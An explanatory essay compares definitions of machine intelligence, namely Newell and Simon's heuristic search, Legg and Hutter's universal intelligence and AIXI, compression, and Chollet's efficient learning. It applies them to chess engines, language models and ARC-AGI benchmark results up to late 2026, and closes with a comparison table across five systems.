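Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out the heuristic search hypothesis in their 1976 Turing Award lecture. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what to try. The hypothesis is that an intelligent system represents possible solutions as patterns of symbols, and solves a problem by generating and modifying these patterns until one passes a test. In chess, any player can recognise checkmate, but generating the moves that lead to it is hard.

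The possibilities usually multiply at every step, and no real system has unlimited time. Newell and Simon therefore held that intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". Suppose a chess player has 35 legal moves at each turn and wants to look six turns ahead, three for each side:

- With every move included, there are 35⁶ = 1,838,265,625 final positions.
- With only the three most promising moves at each turn, there are 3⁶ = 729.

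Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, could have examined all 1.8 billion positions in about nine seconds. A person who examines two or three a second would need two or three decades, but only four to six minutes for the 729. Knowing which three moves to consider at each turn cuts the work by a factor of about 2.5 million. A machine that can examine all 1.8 billion positions could use the same knowledge to look 19 turns ahead instead of six.

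Pruning on this scale is risky. If the best move is among the chosen three 95% of the time, the search keeps the best line of six moves only about 74% of the time. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk, but even with perfect move ordering it has to score about 86,000 positions here.

Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to solving problems, but that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. To solve 7*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 18, one program might try number after number. A program that uses algebra subtracts 2*x* from both sides, subtracts 3, divides by 5 and gets *x* = 3 without a wrong step. Newell and Simon still call this search, with a single branch at each step.

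They also describe a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The problem is whether 31 tiles, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A machine could try every arrangement and find that none works. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every tile covers one of each. Anyone who notices this can rule out every arrangement without trying any.

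On this account, stored knowledge is part of intelligence. Newell and Simon thought a chess master's skill depended on about 50,000 familiar patterns, which let the master recognize good moves instead of searching for them. If critics object that a language model relies on learned patterns, Newell and Simon could reply that experts do too. A model that proposes the right next step of a proof without trying alternatives is doing what they would expect of an expert.

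In 1976, Newell and Simon considered brute force an unpromising way to get good chess, but Deep Blue later relied on it heavily. Their forecast was too pessimistic, but that doesn't refute their definition of intelligence. By that definition, Kasparov would count as the more intelligent player even in the match he lost, because he played about as well with a tiny fraction of the search.

### Unlimited search

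Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left the amount of search out of their definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they wrote this as a formula:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ · *V*

Here *π* is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or an exam. For each environment, *V* is the total reward the agent can expect, which is at most 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

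The factor 2⁻ᴷ gives simple environments much more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in the 30-bit environment, another earns 0.1 in the 10-bit environment, and neither earns anything elsewhere. The second agent's score is more than 100,000 times higher.

Legg and Hutter defend these weights with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation fitting the evidence is the most likely to be right. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. The weights also avoid the problem raised by a theorem that no search method beats any other when results are averaged equally over all possible problems, because the weights are not equal. Newell and Simon had earlier made a similar point informally, arguing that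 if solutions were scattered at random, no system could search for them more intelligently than another, and any difference in success would be luck.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, which quantifies the narrowness McDermott complained about. They rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. The simple program ranks higher because it picks up easy regularities in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

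Looking ahead raises the score. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and collects more than five times as much over those two steps.

The highest possible score goes to AIXI, an agent Hutter had already defined, which works by brute-force search. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far and weights each by 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler explanations count more. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

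Nobody can build AIXI, for two reasons. First, no program can calculate *K* in general. Confirming that a 100-bit program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those may run forever without producing an answer, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. Second, AIXI would have to consider too many futures. With four possible actions and four possible observations at each step, the next 50 steps could go in 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, different ways.

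Legg and Hutter see no reason to include computing limits in their definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Likewise, if Block's imaginary machine, a gigantic table of answers, succeeded across a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care that it was a table. Their formula does penalise trial and error in the environment, because an agent that spends a long time on bad actions loses reward, but it doesn't penalise search inside the agent.

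That difference from Newell and Simon is smaller than it looks, since they were describing systems with limited resources and every real system is one. The formula has more serious problems. The value of *K* depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent ones. They also suspect that people might score no better than some learning programs, because human brains specialise in handling what human senses supply. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and success across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The razor does have odd results. Success at running a realistic hospital would add practically nothing to the score, because simulating the hospital would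 take an enormous program.

The formula is also hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only "asymptotically computable", which means a computer can keep getting closer to the value but never finish calculating it. Researchers have to use a sample of environments instead, and their choice of sample affects the result.

### Compression

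AIXI predicts what will happen next by favouring the shortest programs that reproduce what it has already observed. A short program that reproduces a long record is a compressed version of it, so AIXI's predictions amount to ideal compression. Hutter therefore holds that compressing well is closely tied to acting intelligently. In 2006 he set up a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, reasoning that a program would need to model both English and much of the world to compress it very well.

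Matt Mahoney had earlier proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression. According to Legg and Hutter, the best programs in 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people would need about 1. Llama 2 needed about 0.7 bits per character on Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in its training data. By this test, language models reached human level some years ago.

The usual evidence that compression goes with other abilities is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper measures how well 31 language models with public parameters, all of them now old, compress recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. It reports compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently. A model that uses 30 bits to encode a 50-character sentence scores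 0.6, however many tokens it splits the sentence into. The paper compares this with each model's average score on 12 standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation between bits per character and average test score was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, almost in a straight line.

This is good evidence that compression correlated with ability among models of that generation. Huang and colleagues used text newer than the models, so memorised copies can't explain much of the result. But bigger models with more training tend to do better on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if neither ability caused the other. The test scores were also only a stand-in for intelligence, and the researchers acknowledge that developers can train a model to do well on particular tests.

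They also left out models that had been trained further into chatbots, because such models no longer predict ordinary text well. They cited a common belief that this training changes a model's intelligence little. Reasoning models have undermined this belief. GPT-5, for example, chose much better moves on random chess boards when it reasoned for longer with the same parameters. A model's compression score depends on its parameters, so it doesn't measure what the model gains from reasoning longer.

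Legg and Hutter objected earlier that a powerful compressor may not be easy to turn into a general intelligence. A young child knows a lot about getting around in the world, but little of that knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia. Compression tests also involve no actions, whereas AIXI needs both prediction and search. Good compression is better regarded as one ingredient of intelligence, and the one that language models plainly have.

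### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task with hand-written rules, training data or, in a game like chess, more search. If two players start with the same knowledge and one reaches a given standard after 50 games and the other after 5 million, they are equally skilled, but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

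The idea has a precedent in psychology, where Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. Shalizi's contrast between intelligence and the intellect of a whole culture is similar. Chollet wants to measure fluid intelligence.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, designs puzzles that need almost no knowledge beyond what any person has, such as that objects persist and can be counted. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids as examples, then another pair with one grid missing. In each example, the right-hand grid might show the shape on the left reflected in a grey line. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and draw the missing grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for scoring are hidden.

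Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, lists a top score of 24%. ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6% and the best loop, in which a program has a model repeatedly revise its answers, at 54%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry reached 91.25% on the hidden puzzles in December 2026.

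| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop, December 2025 | 54% | $30 |
| Chen's competition entry, December 2026 | 91.25% | – |

ARC Prize reports costs because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Legg and Hutter use the example of a rat to argue directly against this.

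Some of the best entries propose solutions and check them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model each write and test programs to transform the grids. Another step then inspects and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, using four Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours without an internet connection.

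### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to act to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

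The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took. To set the human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own paper, reports that people can solve every game. A program that tries everything may also finish, but it takes many more actions and scores badly. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the score penalises search in the environment but not search inside the system.

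When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best language model scored 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then reported that the model did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With those settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the foundation's leaderboard had got past the first.

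The foundation has since reported results for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores and costs for that model, and Faisal gives the newest scores for the other models.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
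|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The model used its own compact notation to record each game's objects, positions and rules, along with its plans. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote search programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. Zeng's group got 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and use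 it to plan.

These systems search mostly inside a model of the game that they have built from a few observations. Newell and Simon would recognise this as finding a good representation of a problem, a subject they considered largely unexplored in 1976. Memory seems to matter more than extra thinking before each action. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

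It is less clear that a high score shows intelligence in Chollet's strict sense. His definition takes into account what a system learned beforehand, but the test counts its actions in the game and not the trillions of tokens it was trained on. People also bring years of experience to the games, and there is no agreed way to compare the two kinds of experience. People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid about $12.78 for each game a person attempted, so the $18,817 that GPT-6 Astra's best run cost would have paid for about 1,470 attempts.

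ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027, is meant to require new ideas.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, wrote an essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that bears on all of these definitions, though it doesn't offer its own. Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while and then holds them back. General methods that use ever more computing power eventually overtake these systems, and the two that seem to scale without limit are search and learning. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

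The history of chess programs only partly supports Sutton. Deep Blue improved between its two matches mainly because its team added chess knowledge. Stockfish is better evidence for his view, since it became much stronger when a network trained on the results of searches replaced its hand-written rules. So knowledge that reduces the amount of search needed doesn't have to come from people, because a machine can learn it from search.

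Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tried the opposite approach on ARC-AGI-2. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that compress a puzzle's examples, using hand-built pattern-matchers to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, far below the best learned systems, as Sutton would predict. But it cost $0.000035 per puzzle, less than 1/5,000 of what the 2025 competition winner cost, which matters a good deal if efficiency is part of intelligence.

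Sutton and Chollet can both be right. Computing power may be what makes systems improve, and a system may still deserve little credit for skill that came from computing power alone. Scaled-up learning has also produced systems that do very well on Chollet's tests, so by that measure it has given them some ability to learn new things.

### Five systems compared

The table applies each definition to five systems. The web search engine is a traditional one without AI-written answers, and the language model alone is one that answers without tools or long reasoning.

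| System | Newell and Simon: knowledge that saves search | Legg and Hutter: success across environments | Hutter: compression | Chollet: efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search engine | Little. It ranks stored pages and generates no solutions | Very low. It does one job | Low. It stores text but predicts little | None. It learns no new tasks |
| Tablebase | Little. Its builders searched every position beforehand | Very low. It covers a sliver of one game | None. A short program can regenerate it | None |
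| Deep Blue | Some, in chess, alongside enormous search | Very low. It only plays chess | Little. Its evaluation function condenses some chess | Very low. Its designers supplied the skill |
| Language model alone | High where it goes straight to the right step | Fairly high. It handles many kinds of task | Very high | Uncertain. It depends on what its training covered |
| Model that proposes and checks | High, if its guesses are good | Highest of the five, where something can check the answer | Same as the model alone | High on ARC-AGI-3, leaving out its training |

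Verdicts on whether Deep Blue and the tablebase are intelligent differ only because the definitions do. We know how both machines work, and no experiment could change a critic's verdict. Tablebases are an awkward case for Newell and Simon because a program that uses one needs no search, which looks perfectly economical. But they equated intelligence with extracting information from a problem's structure and using it, and a tablebase only stores the results after its builders have gone through every position.

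The two rows for language models depend much more on facts. Under Newell and Simon's account, a model's intelligence depends on how many wrong guesses it makes for each right one. FunSearch needed about a million programs to find its record collection of points, so its model's knowledge reduced the search less than a mathematician might have hoped, though random guessing would have needed far more programs. For the Riemann proof, outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

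Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a language model's intelligence depends on how it does in environments unlike any in its training text, and the ARC-AGI-3 games are a small sample of those. Under Chollet's definition, the games are evidence of intelligence only if they were new to the model. The foundation keeps its scoring games hidden, and ARC Prize (2026) says that this makes them impossible to memorise. Hiding the games rules out stored solutions, but it doesn't show how much the model had already learned from the thousands of other games described, programmed and explained online. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can measure that without the training text.
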